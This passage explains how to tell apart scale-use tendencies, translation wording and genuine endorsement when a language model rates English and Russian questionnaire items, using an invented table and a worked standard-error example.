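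Real scale use might depend on the language of the items as well, and then this table would confuse it with a wording effect. The reversed items help here, because they separate endorsement from a general lean toward higher or lower options. With no country named, the invented model would give:

| | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Endorsement | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
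| All Russian, inferred country | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| All Russian, wording of ordinary items | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| All Russian, scale use | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

A general tendency to give lower ratings in one language lowers the ratings of both ordinary and reversed items, whereas weaker endorsement lowers those of the ordinary items and raises those of the reversed ones. If a translation makes only the ordinary items sound harsher, their ratings fall while those of the reversed items stay the same. The calculation would then wrongly count half the drop as weaker endorsement and half as a general tendency to rate lower. Testing paraphrases would reveal this error, because other translations of the same items should bring the score back up.

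A Russian word for "loyalty" that sounds colder than the English one is harder to detect, because it would have the same effect on the answers as weaker endorsement of loyalty. The model would agree less with the ordinary statements and more with a statement such as "Loyalty to one's country is outdated." Researchers can separate the two explanations only by using versions that avoid the word. If endorsement is still lower in Russian in those versions, whichever country the prompt names, the best explanation is that the model really does treat loyalty differently in Russian.

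A real model would probably show a mixture. Suppose the country items average 4.0 in the all-English condition and 2.8 in the all-Russian one, a gap of 1.2. Naming the United States in both conditions narrows the gap to 0.7, and also using English instructions and labels in both narrows it to 0.4. If the effects add up, the inferred country accounts for 0.5 points of the original gap, the instructions and labels for 0.3, and the items for the remaining 0.4.

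That last 0.4 could be chance, depending on how much scores vary across paraphrases. If the scores for the eight versions in each language have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the two language averages has a standard error of 0.25, and 0.4 could easily be chance. With 13 versions in each language, the same difference would be about two standard errors from zero.
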